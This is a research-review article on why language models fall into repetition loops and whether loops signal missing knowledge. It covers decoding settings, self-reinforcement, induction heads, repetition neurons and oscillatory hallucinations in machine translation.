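# Repetition loops in language models as a sign of missing knowledge

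## What a repetition loop is and what it could reveal

A repetition loop occurs when a language model repeats the same span of text without making progress, often until it reaches its length limit. Loops are a long-standing fault of neural text generation, and they persist in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A loop wastes computation and usually leaves the user without an answer. If models loop mainly when they lack the knowledge or ability they need, a loop is a warning of this that anyone can see in the output. But loops reveal little about what a model knows if they come from the way software turns its predictions into text.

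Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* They asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, to list the 88 modern constellations in alphabetical order. The first 47 entries were mostly correct and ended with Virgo. Entry 48 was Volans, which does follow Virgo in the alphabet, but so was every entry from 49 to 88. Virgo is 86th in the full list, so the model had skipped about forty names and reached the end of the alphabet with 41 entries still to fill. It may have been unable to recall the missing names, or it may have been able to recall them but kept repeating Volans because the repetition had already started.

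### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it processes all the text so far, including its own output, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. Raschka explains in an online guide to language models that this cycle has no paragraph-level check for repetition, and that a phrase that has appeared twice can become more likely to appear a third time.

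Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. The most common adjustment is temperature. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0 is the same as greedy decoding.

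Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) describes top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value p, then rescaling their probabilities. Setting p to 0 gives greedy decoding, and setting it to 1 keeps the whole vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.

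Discarding unlikely tokens keeps stray words out of the text, but it can also prevent the model from leaving a loop. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.97, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that token, and the 3% chance of escape becomes zero. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) works out when this "escape mass" vanishes. This matters for the constellation list because Lazaridis and colleagues did not use greedy decoding, but sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64. With these settings, sampling becomes greedy in practice once one token is probable enough.

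A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains. A presence penalty deducts a fixed amount once for any token already used, while a frequency penalty grows with each use. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that all these penalties apply even to a line break or a speaker's label, merely because it has occurred before. With a strong penalty, another Gemma 4 model stopped writing `writeln!`, a real command in the programming language Rust, and invented `writable!`. Weidmann and colleagues propose penalising a token only when it would extend an exact copy of an earlier span, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the copy.

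### Token entropy

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Four candidates with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.24 bits. Four equally likely candidates give 2 bits. When one token is certain, entropy is zero.

Entropy tends to fall as a loop sets in. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) plotted entropy for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. It fluctuated constantly during normal reasoning, then dropped sharply towards zero when a loop began. Here, "entropy collapse" means this drop within a single output.

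Researchers who study training use the same name for a different kind of collapse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns reward for answers that a program can check. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a mathematics model this way and tracked its average entropy. The average fell, and the model's responses to a given question grew more alike. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also treats entropy as a proxy for the variety of reasoning paths that a model can sample. This collapse affects the model as a whole and happens over many training steps. The model's average entropy is not enough to tell whether a particular answer will fall into a loop.

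### Kinds of loop, and how researchers count them

A verbatim loop repeats exactly the same tokens. Mahaut and Franzon define it formally as a sequence in which, from some position onwards, every token equals the token n places later, where n is the length of the cycle. A soft loop repeats content within a changing frame, such as the rising numbers in the constellation list. A semantic loop repeats the same idea in different words.

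A single output can shift from one kind of repetition to another. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of a reasoning trace into 200 clusters based on the model's internal activity as it wrote each one. Before the trace began repeating itself verbatim, it was already cycling through the same few clusters in differently worded sentences.

Research groups define loops differently. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a "doom loop" is a span that a model repeats until its context is full. Lazaridis and colleagues use the phrase only for thousands of tokens of self-correction over one uncertain fact, which need not repeat any exact wording. *Right On Q* (2026) does not count that behaviour as looping. Its instructions to labellers require about eight consecutive repetitions of a unit, or about 1,000 characters of stuck text. Repetitions can include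 trivial changes, such as a counter, but rewording does not count, "however unproductive".

Automatic detectors need more precise rules. Most look for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) counts a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. That rule would miss the constellation list, since any ten tokens of it include a number that changes. Liquid AI's detector requires a section to repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues combine two tests. One looks for a cycle of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times at the end of the output. The other removes list numbers and looks for four consecutive lines with the same content, so it detects the repeated Volans entries.

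Cruder measures summarise a whole text in one number. In the eight-token string "a b a b a b a b", only two tokens are distinct, so the share of distinct tokens is 0.25. The string contains five overlapping four-token sequences, of which two are distinct, so its "distinct-4" score is 0.4. A compression ratio divides the size of a text by its size after compression by a standard program, and repetitive text shrinks the most. None of these numbers can be used to tell a fault from repetition that belongs in the text. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, and a model that writes them out is doing the division correctly. The share of distinct tokens also falls as any text gets longer, because common words recur.

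The choice of detection rule changes the results a good deal. Lazaridis and colleagues ran two detectors on the same 400 outputs from another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 of them, and their own flagged 74. They then asked people to judge 81 Gemma outputs without seeing either detector's decisions. The reviewers initially disagreed on 12 outputs, but eventually agreed that 44 of the 81 were repetitive. Lazaridis and colleagues' detector caught 36 of these, with five false alarms, while Liquid AI's caught 26, with one. Most of the outputs Liquid AI's detector missed were lists that ended up repeating one answer. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without its detection rule, and rates from different studies are seldom comparable.

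### What "not knowing" can mean

The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can reliably answer or do and what it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the idea, represents a piece of knowledge as a set of questions with their correct answers. A model is counted as right on a question when it assigns the correct answer a probability above some threshold. The survey defines three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary encloses what the model gets right under every wording a tester has tried. The parametric boundary encloses what the model would get right under at least one possible wording. The universal boundary encloses everything that people know and can express as questions and answers.

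A loop on one prompt can mark at most the outward boundary, which may differ from the parametric boundary. Vulpecula, the 88th constellation name, should have followed Volans in E2B's list. If E2B answers yes when asked directly whether Vulpecula is a constellation, then the model contained the fact and the list prompt failed to elicit it. Showing that knowledge is missing from the model requires asking for it in other ways.

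The survey is mostly about facts, but a model can reach its limits in other ways. Its input may be unlike anything in its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to handle a language with few written resources. A problem may also be too hard even when the model has every fact it needs. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, call this limit the capability boundary and define it as the line between the questions a model ends up solving under a fixed test set-up and those it does not.

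That last definition is practical, but it creates a problem for studying loops. A model that loops until its token budget runs out has not solved the question, so the question falls outside the capability boundary whatever caused the loop. A finding that loops cluster beyond the boundary is therefore partly true by definition, unless someone also checks whether the model solves the same question when it does not loop.

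Researchers describe all three conditions in terms of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more or better training. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) attributes it to prompts outside the training distribution or in domains the model has had too little exposure to. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the subject. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra training would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. Token entropy does not distinguish the two kinds, because it is 1 bit both for a model that correctly gives heads a 50% chance and for a model that splits its probability evenly between two names because it never learned which is right.

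### Two explanations that can both be true

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Loops to Oops* that models fall back on repetition when they lack knowledge. When a model has no plausible new continuation, it repeats text it has already produced, because that text is still plausible in context. Repetition is the simplest of several fallbacks they describe, and the most complex is hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unconnected to the input. On this view, E2B ran out of constellations it could recall at roughly the point where it listed Volans a second time.

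The rival explanation is that loops are an artifact of decoding and training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) identifies two schools of thought within this explanation. One traces loops to repetition in the training text, and the other to the trained network, particularly its induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. A result from Mahaut and Franzon supports the artifact view. They gave an older open model the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue by greedy decoding. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases, though an unfinished sentence can continue in many acceptable ways and seldom requires one particular fact. Raschka adds more mundane causes, such as a wrong chat template or a program that misses the token marking the end of an answer.

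Low entropy in a loop may be weaker evidence for the artifact view than it first seems. A model deep in a loop gives almost all the probability to one next token, whereas missing knowledge would be expected to produce uncertainty. But Ivgi and colleagues point out that a fallback, once under way, may itself raise the scores of certain tokens, so that the probabilities no longer show the uncertainty behind it. E2B can therefore give "Volans" a probability near 1 as the next word even when it has no constellation to put there.

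The two explanations also address somewhat different questions, namely why a loop starts and why it continues. Liquid AI combines them. In its account, a model that is uncertain or stuck tends to choose words that training has made too likely, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Each repetition of the same text then makes another more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement, and decoding at low temperature keeps the model from leaving the loop. Duan and colleagues give a similar explanation for reasoning models, in which an impasse triggers the loop and self-reinforcing attention sustains it.

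*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) expresses the distinction as an upper bound on the chance of a long loop. The bound is the risk of entering a loop multiplied by pⁿ, where p is the chance of staying in it at each step and n is the number of steps. Small changes in p therefore have a large effect on long loops. If p is 99%, about 37% of loops last 100 steps, but if p is 95%, only about 0.6% do. A modest change to the decoding settings or the training can thus eliminate most long loops without changing the model's knowledge.

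So the same gap in knowledge may produce a loop under one setting and a confident wrong answer under another. Loops can also have triggers other than missing knowledge. Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits arise mainly in arithmetic that calls for very long written expansions, and they attribute these loops to the length of the repetitive context. Mahaut and Franzon got the same repeated text out of a model in two ways, once after an ordinary sentence and once by giving it two copies of the passage to continue. The model's confidence was high from the first cycle after the ordinary sentence, but started low and rose with each cycle after the copies. Since both methods produced the same text, a loop's text alone cannot show which explanation applies.

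### What a useful signal would need

Whether loops are a usable sign of missing knowledge depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of real failures that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Both are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate and still be useless. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a detector built to catch loops before they start, which succeeded in 64% to 76% of cases but had a false positive rate of 24% to 34%.

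That detector predicts loops. Using loops to detect missing knowledge requires different measurements. Suppose a model loops on 40 of 100 questions it cannot answer and on 10 of 100 questions it can. The detection rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 10%. The model doesn't loop on the other 60 unanswerable questions, so a reader who took the absence of a loop as reassurance would accept whatever it wrote there, including hallucinations. An evaluation on any task therefore has to measure how often the model loops when it lacks the knowledge, how often it lacks the knowledge but doesn't loop, and how often it loops when it has the knowledge. Many studies of loops measure only one of these.

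## Open-ended text: the case that decoding and training data cause loops

In open-ended generation, such as continuing a story or news report, a model that lacks a particular fact can usually write about something else. Loops in this setting are therefore hard to attribute to missing knowledge, and much of the evidence that decoding and training data cause loops comes from this setting.

### One model, with and without loops

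*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of decoding the same model, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. With each method, the model wrote 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, continuing the openings of web documents that were not in its training data. The openings were at most 40 tokens long. A passage counted as a loop if it ended with at least three copies of a phrase of two or more tokens. One of the methods was beam search, which is related to greedy decoding but keeps several partial texts at once, here 16, and extends the most probable ones.

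| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k of 40 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the unaltered probabilities | 0.22% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop in almost three-quarters of passages. Sampling from the same model did so in about one passage in 450, slightly less often than human writers did.

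The model had the same weights, and so the same knowledge, under every decoding method, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why it loops under one method and not another. Loops also don't seem to require a gap in knowledge, since these openings were ordinary, with many acceptable continuations, and the same model could nearly always continue such openings without looping.

But the sampled passages were not always good. One prompt was an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the model credited the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. With unaltered sampling, it drifted into nonsense about cattle and television reporters. In another sampled passage, about stranded whales, it made up an animal called the "umidauda". Sampling can therefore replace a loop with an invention,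 which is harder to spot. Holtzman and colleagues did not check facts, so their loop rates don't measure how often the model lacked knowledge.

Holtzman and colleagues explain the loops by arguing that people don't write the most predictable text. They used perplexity to measure how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 12 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely ones. Human text scored 12.38, text from top-p sampling 13.13 and text from greedy decoding 1.50. The researchers suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so always picking the most probable token makes text less like human writing and more repetitive.

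Models newer than GPT-2 loop less in ordinary prose. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that, with the developers' recommended sampling settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prose prompts and Llama-3.1-8B on 7%. On prompts for structured output such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped on 21% and Llama-3.1-8B on 16%.

The same experiments also tested what a model writes when changing the decoding removes its loops. With default settings, 54 of Llama's 360 structured outputs looped until they hit the length limit, and the model produced on average 66% of the items requested. Unaltered sampling stopped all 54 loops, but the share of items fell to 47%. A penalty aimed at repeated continuations also stopped them all and raised the share to 73%, so the model could produce other items in the space the loops had taken up. It is unclear whether those items were correct. On 24 tasks with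 reference answers, outputs scored lower with the penalty than with the default settings, perhaps partly because the penalty also discourages repetition that belongs in an answer.

### How a repetition feeds itself

Greedy decoding alone doesn't explain why a model keeps preferring a sentence it has just written. Self-reinforcement, which Holtzman and colleagues had noticed, is part of the explanation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a model similar in size to GPT-2 Large that they had trained on Wikipedia articles.

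They took a sentence, added 100 more copies of it after the original, and fed the result to the model. They then measured the probability the model gave each token in each copy. For example, if the sentence is "I love oranges.", the model first predicts "oranges" from "I love" alone, and the second time from "I love oranges. I love". Any rise in the probability of "oranges" comes from the earlier copy. Because the researchers supplied the text, the result doesn't depend on a decoding method. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

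One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, counting even small rises. With more copies, the average probability rose further and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues found that the share of tokens that had both risen in probability and become the model's first choice also grew. This share matters more for greedy decoding, which repeats a sentence in full only if every one of its tokens is the first choice.

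Small increases in each token's probability compound over a sentence. If the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of sampling the whole sentence again rises from about 12% to 82%.

Sentences with a higher initial probability also reinforced themselves faster. The Wikipedia and book sentences reached a high probability after a few copies, while the random strings took longer. Greedy decoding builds sentences from the most probable tokens, so it produces the kind of text that is easiest to repeat. Sampling counteracts this because it produces less probable sentences and can also depart from a copy by chance.

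The random strings in the experiment show most clearly that self-reinforcement doesn't need a gap in knowledge. One of them began "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine", which states nothing that a model could know or fail to know, yet its tokens still became more probable with each repetition. Self-reinforcement would therefore act on a sentence whether or not the model wrote it out of ignorance.

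The effect also appears in newer models. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* repeated the measurement on eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. With a top-p of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated spans locked, depending on the model, meaning that the token continuing the loop was the only candidate left at every step. None locked under unaltered sampling. However, loops can persist without locking. At temperature 0.6 with no tokens discarded, 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit, compared with 59 under the default settings.

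Xu and colleagues also reduced the effect by fine-tuning their model on artificially repeated sentences and penalising it unless the probability of each token halved from one copy to the next. The share of duplicate sentences in greedy output fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and next-token accuracy on real text rose from 39% to 42%. A model can evidently loop much less without losing general ability, though the small gain in accuracy means it may also have learned something new.

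### Where the habit of copying comes from

People very rarely write the same sentence twice in a row (about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data). But they do repeat words and phrases, and *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) argues that models learn to loop from this normal repetition.

The researchers first looked for a correlation between repetition in training data and repetition in model output. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal opinions and scientific papers, and sorted the passages in each by how many two-token sequences occurred more than once. They cut each sorted collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models' output contained more than ten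 times as much repetition as their training data.

Sorted passages may also differ in other ways, such as subject or style, so Li and colleagues next ran an intervention on the full data. When a sequence of words occurred more than once in a training passage, they hid its occurrences from the model's attention 60% of the time, so the model had to predict the next word without them. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen words. On Wikipedia text, the share of four-token sequences in the greedy output that were duplicates fell from 32.6% to 2.1%. The control reduced it to 22.7%, so about a third of the reduction came from hiding words of any kind. Results on legal text and general web text were similar.

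The treated model looped far less even though it was worse at predicting real text, with its perplexity rising from 22.0 to 28.3. If loops mainly reflected how little a model had learned, this weaker model should have looped more. The higher perplexity also suggests why models learn to copy. Words tied to a passage's subject tend to recur, and when Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of such words from an ordinary GPT-2 model, it became noticeably worse at predicting the next one. Copying helps a model predict text that people have written, but it can cause loops when the model reads its own output.

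An earlier account attributes loops to the training objective. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next token in human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that this objective depends too little on which token the model ranks first, and not at all on the quality of longer passages. They added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty rises from about 0.1 when p is 0.1 to 2.3 when p is 0.9. A token is unwanted if it has already appeared in the text or if it extends a repeated sequence in the model's own output. When Xu and colleagues tested the method with both kinds of penalty, duplicate four-token sequences fell from 44.2% to 7.6%, but the text often had little to do with the prompt.

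Li and colleagues reply that their own method kept the standard objective and still removed most repetition, so the objective can't be the root of the problem. They believe unlikelihood training works because it, too, stops the model from learning to copy repeated words. This is plausible, but hiding repeated words also deprives the model of practice in copying, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the text from that of the copying mechanism the model learns from it.

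Some evidence also suggests that training data doesn't fully explain loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* compared families of models trained on the same collection of text. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starting pairs, while GPT-Neo-125m, which is of similar size, did so from 5%. However, a two-token window is very different from normal use, and the two families differ in many details of their training.

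### The parts of the network that copy

Copying has an identifiable mechanism inside the network. Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads. The first marks each token with information about the token before it. The second, called the induction head, uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head makes "sat" more likely.

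The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it could explain the self-reinforcement of meaningless strings. It also lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, the models lost much of this ability, but the test did not measure loops. The link to loops comes from other work. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which these heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of others. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) raises the concern that interfering with these heads to prevent loops could also damage a model's ability to learn from examples.

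In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui studied individual neurons, the small units between the attention layers. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active. Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero in new looping texts, starting where the repetition began, and the number of texts that looped fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. They attribute roughly 30% of the problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained.

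They also did the reverse, boosting the same neurons partway through texts that hadn't looped. More of the texts then began to repeat. In one, about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence normally and then began copying sentences from before the boost. But boosting randomly chosen neurons also made many texts loop, though fewer, so general disruption of the network can also cause repetition.

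Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, worked with features instead, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to correspond to a single recognisable concept. They amplified features one at a time and labelled those that made the output highly repetitive "repetition features". Many of these related to names, times or mathematics. On questions that asked GPT-2 small for a list, amplifying all the repetition features in one layer raised a repetition score from 0.37 to 0.72, while amplifying the same number of other features left it at 0.37. This increase was almost guaranteed, because Yao and colleagues had chosen the features for causing repetition when amplified. Suppressing the features is a better test, and it lowered the score to 0.19. On other kinds of question, where the model repeated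 itself less to begin with, suppression made little difference.

### What starts a loop

These experiments explain well why loops continue, but most of them start after repetition has already begun. Xu and colleagues pasted in the repeated copies themselves. Hiraoka and Inui chose neurons that were active once repetition had begun, and switched them off only from that point. Boosting neurons or features can start a loop, but that doesn't show the same activity starts loops in normal use.

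Mahaut and Franzon found signs that starting a loop and continuing it involve different parts of the network. They measured how much each attention head in Pythia-1.4B favoured the token that would continue a loop. When a loop arose after an ordinary sentence, many heads contributed a little from the start. Two heads that also responded to deliberately pasted copies became strongly active only at the second cycle, when the text contained enough repetition to copy from. These copying heads therefore seem to continue a loop that something else started.

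Missing knowledge could still trigger loops that depend on the decoding method. Suppose a model has finished a paragraph and assigns a 10% probability to repeating an earlier sentence, with the other 90% split evenly among 20 new ones, at 4.5% each. Sampling would repeat the old sentence one time in ten. Greedy decoding would repeat it every time, and self-reinforcement would then make the next repetition more likely. The model might have split its probability this way because all 20 sentences would be fine, or because it lacked the knowledge to pick the right one. Sampling would usually avoid the loop in both cases, so the contrast Holtzman and colleagues found between decoding methods can't rule out missing knowledge as a trigger.

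Mahaut and Franzon measured high confidence from the first cycle of such loops, which is some evidence against this explanation because it suggests that the model did not have several similarly likely options. But they averaged over all the tokens in a cycle, typically about 25, so one uncertain choice at the start of a sentence would hardly affect the average.

Settling the question would take an experiment that varies only what the model knows, and none of the studies above does this. Changes to decoding, neurons or features leave the stored knowledge in place. Changes to training data or objectives may alter it, but nobody measured what the models knew before and after.

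Comparing models of different sizes is a closer test of whether missing knowledge causes loops, since larger models generally know more. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell sharply up to about 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive under greedy decoding. In Mahaut and Franzon's tests, 98.9% of ordinary sentences led to loops in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The rate was 82.5% at 1.4 billion parameters and 83.1% at 6.9 billion. Greater knowledge may explain the early improvement, but if so, it should have reduced repetition in the larger models too. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in many ways besides knowledge, including how well they copy.

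Yao and colleagues found that all three of their models repeated themselves more on harder, academic questions than on simple ones. GPT-2 small, for example, had a repetition score of 0.25 on academic questions and 0.18 on simple ones. The missing-knowledge account predicts this difference, but Yao and colleagues did not check which questions the models could answer. Their score also counts every repeated word, so a correct academic answer that keeps using the same technical term would be rated more repetitive.

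Open-ended text therefore gives evidence about only one of the three rates needed to test loops as a warning sign. A model can loop very often when no particular knowledge is required, at least under greedy decoding. Measuring the other two rates requires tasks that have a right answer.

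## Machine translation: repeated phrases on unfamiliar sentences

Translation is easier to check than open-ended text because anyone who knows both languages can compare the output with the source sentence. Before large language models were used for translation, researchers were already studying severe failures in neural machine translation systems, which are networks trained on sentences paired with their translations. These systems generate text as a language model does, but they also use the source sentence at every step.

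### Oscillatory and detached hallucinations

In translation research, a hallucination is an output that is disconnected from the source sentence. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes oscillatory hallucinations, which are wrong translations with a repeating phrase, from detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source.

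Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give examples from a German–English system. One German sentence explained that people speak of "aporia" when the rules make a compromise impossible. The system translated this as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Another sentence described moving into a room, opening the windows and marvelling at the view, and the system translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Some detached translations keep a detail from the source. For example, a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel there.

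Counts of oscillatory output include some brief repetitions as well as repetition loops. The aporia sentence, for example, repeats a phrase once and then ends.

### Text from an unfamiliar field

In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English system only on medical text, then tested it on software text, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the other four. A system trained on all five kinds of text averaged 35.4 on those four, so much of the drop came from gaps in the first system's training.

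The study's main author then rated 100 sentence pairs from each field, without knowing which system produced each translation. The author judged accuracy with the source in view and fluency from the translation alone. On medical text, only 1% to 2% of translations had content unrelated to the source. On the unfamiliar text, 35% of the neural system's translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% for an older statistical system and 2% for the human translations mixed in as a control. Relying on a single rater is a weakness, but the gap between the two systems is large.

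In one case, a system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a statement about drugs in patients with kidney problems. The output contains no loop, so a repetition check would miss the error. Müller and colleagues explain that a neural translator is in effect a language model of English, guided by a representation of the source. If the source differs too much from the training data, the system can seemingly ignore it and still produce good medical English.

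The study did not count loops separately, so it does not show how often the neural system looped. It reports that 84% of the system's out-of-domain translations were inadequate, which means many were neither accurate nor fluent, and some of those may have looped. The results do show that a system often fails on unfamiliar text without looping.

### Loops on sentences seen a thousand times

Raunak and colleagues asked whether particular errors in the training data lead to particular kinds of hallucination. They started with 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and added 21,000 wrong pairs, arranged in a different pattern for each of four systems. They then tested each system on the same 21 sentences, translating in both directions. The counts below are out of 21, with German to English first.

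| Wrong pairs added to the training data | Oscillatory | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| All different sources, all different translations | 0 and 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Different sources, each paired with one of 21 recurring translations | 1 and 0 | 8 and 2 |
| The 21 test sentences, each paired with 1,000 different translations | 16 and 10 | Not reported |

When a few wrong translations recurred across many sources, the system tended to copy one of them word for word, producing detached output. When the same source recurred with many conflicting translations, the output was oscillatory. In the fourth pattern, each test sentence appeared 1,000 times with the same wrong translation, and the system memorised that translation.

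The sentences that triggered the most repetition were therefore ones the system had been trained on 1,000 times. On ordinary test sentences, the system performed about as well as the one without added errors, with a German-to-English BLEU score of 34.0 compared with 33.7. If training on contradictory examples can also cause loops, a loop doesn't necessarily mean that the input was unfamiliar.

In a narrower sense, though, the system did lack knowledge, because its training had left it with no settled translation for those 21 sentences. If 1,000 unrelated translations compete, the most probable next words are likely to be common ones that fit almost anywhere. For one sentence, the system kept repeating "has been" and "the past". This fits the view of Ivgi and colleagues that models repeat themselves when they have no plausible new continuation. Raunak and colleagues suggest that conflicting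 translations destabilize the part of the network that writes the output, but they did not test that mechanism. The experiment was also small, and its errors were artificial.

In a second experiment, the researchers put one common word in front of each of the 100 training sentences that their systems had memorised most strongly. This caused hallucinations on 51 of them, compared with 1 of 100 randomly chosen sentences. The systems could translate the original sentences, so hallucinating on the altered ones did not mean that they lacked the knowledge. The researchers did not report how many of these hallucinations were oscillatory.

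### How often translations loop, and what catches them

Guerreiro and colleagues studied translation failures without adding errors to the source sentences or changing the subject matter. They trained a system on two-thirds of a German–English collection and had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. Several automatic detectors flagged suspicious translations, and professional translators assessed 3,415 of them, judging 2,048 correct and finding ordinary errors in 1,073. The remaining 294 were hallucinations, of which 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached.

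Fewer than a third of the hallucinations involved repetition. These figures don't give the rate in everyday use, because the researchers had selected likely failures.

One detector looked for repetition by counting how often the most frequent four-token sequence occurred in the translation and in the source. It flagged a translation if the translation's count exceeded the source's by at least two and a separate quality score put the translation among the worst 1%. Comparing the two texts allows for repetition that belongs in the source, which a compression-ratio check on the output alone can't do. The detector flagged none of the correct translations, but it caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory ones and 11% of all 294 hallucinations. It would miss the aporia sentence, where "the name of aporia" occurs twice, only one more than any sequence in the source.

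The system's own confidence worked better. For a translation of L tokens, the researchers calculated

score = (1/L) Σ log P(yₖ | source, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where yₖ is the kth token. This is the average log-probability that the system gave to the tokens it chose, and a low score means low confidence. It was the best detector that didn't need a human translation for comparison. For oscillatory output, however, a separate model that estimates translation quality did better. Self-reinforcement may be part of the reason, since it would raise the score of repeated text, but the study did not test this.

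Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. They took 200 translations with low confidence scores and generated ten alternatives for each, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. They then used the quality-estimation model to pick the best one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. They conclude that most hallucinations are "bad luck" during generation, since the same system could usually translate the sentence. Most of these failures, including loops, were therefore poor evidence of missing knowledge.

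### Large language models as translators

Large language models can also repeat themselves when translating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave Llama 2 7B one example translation and then new sentences to translate. The model repeated a string until generation ended in 1.4% of translations from English to German and 1.5% from English to Chinese, but only 0.2% and 0.4% in the opposite directions. From English to Chinese, looping translations were much worse, with a BLEU score of 2.1 compared with 29.5 for normal ones.

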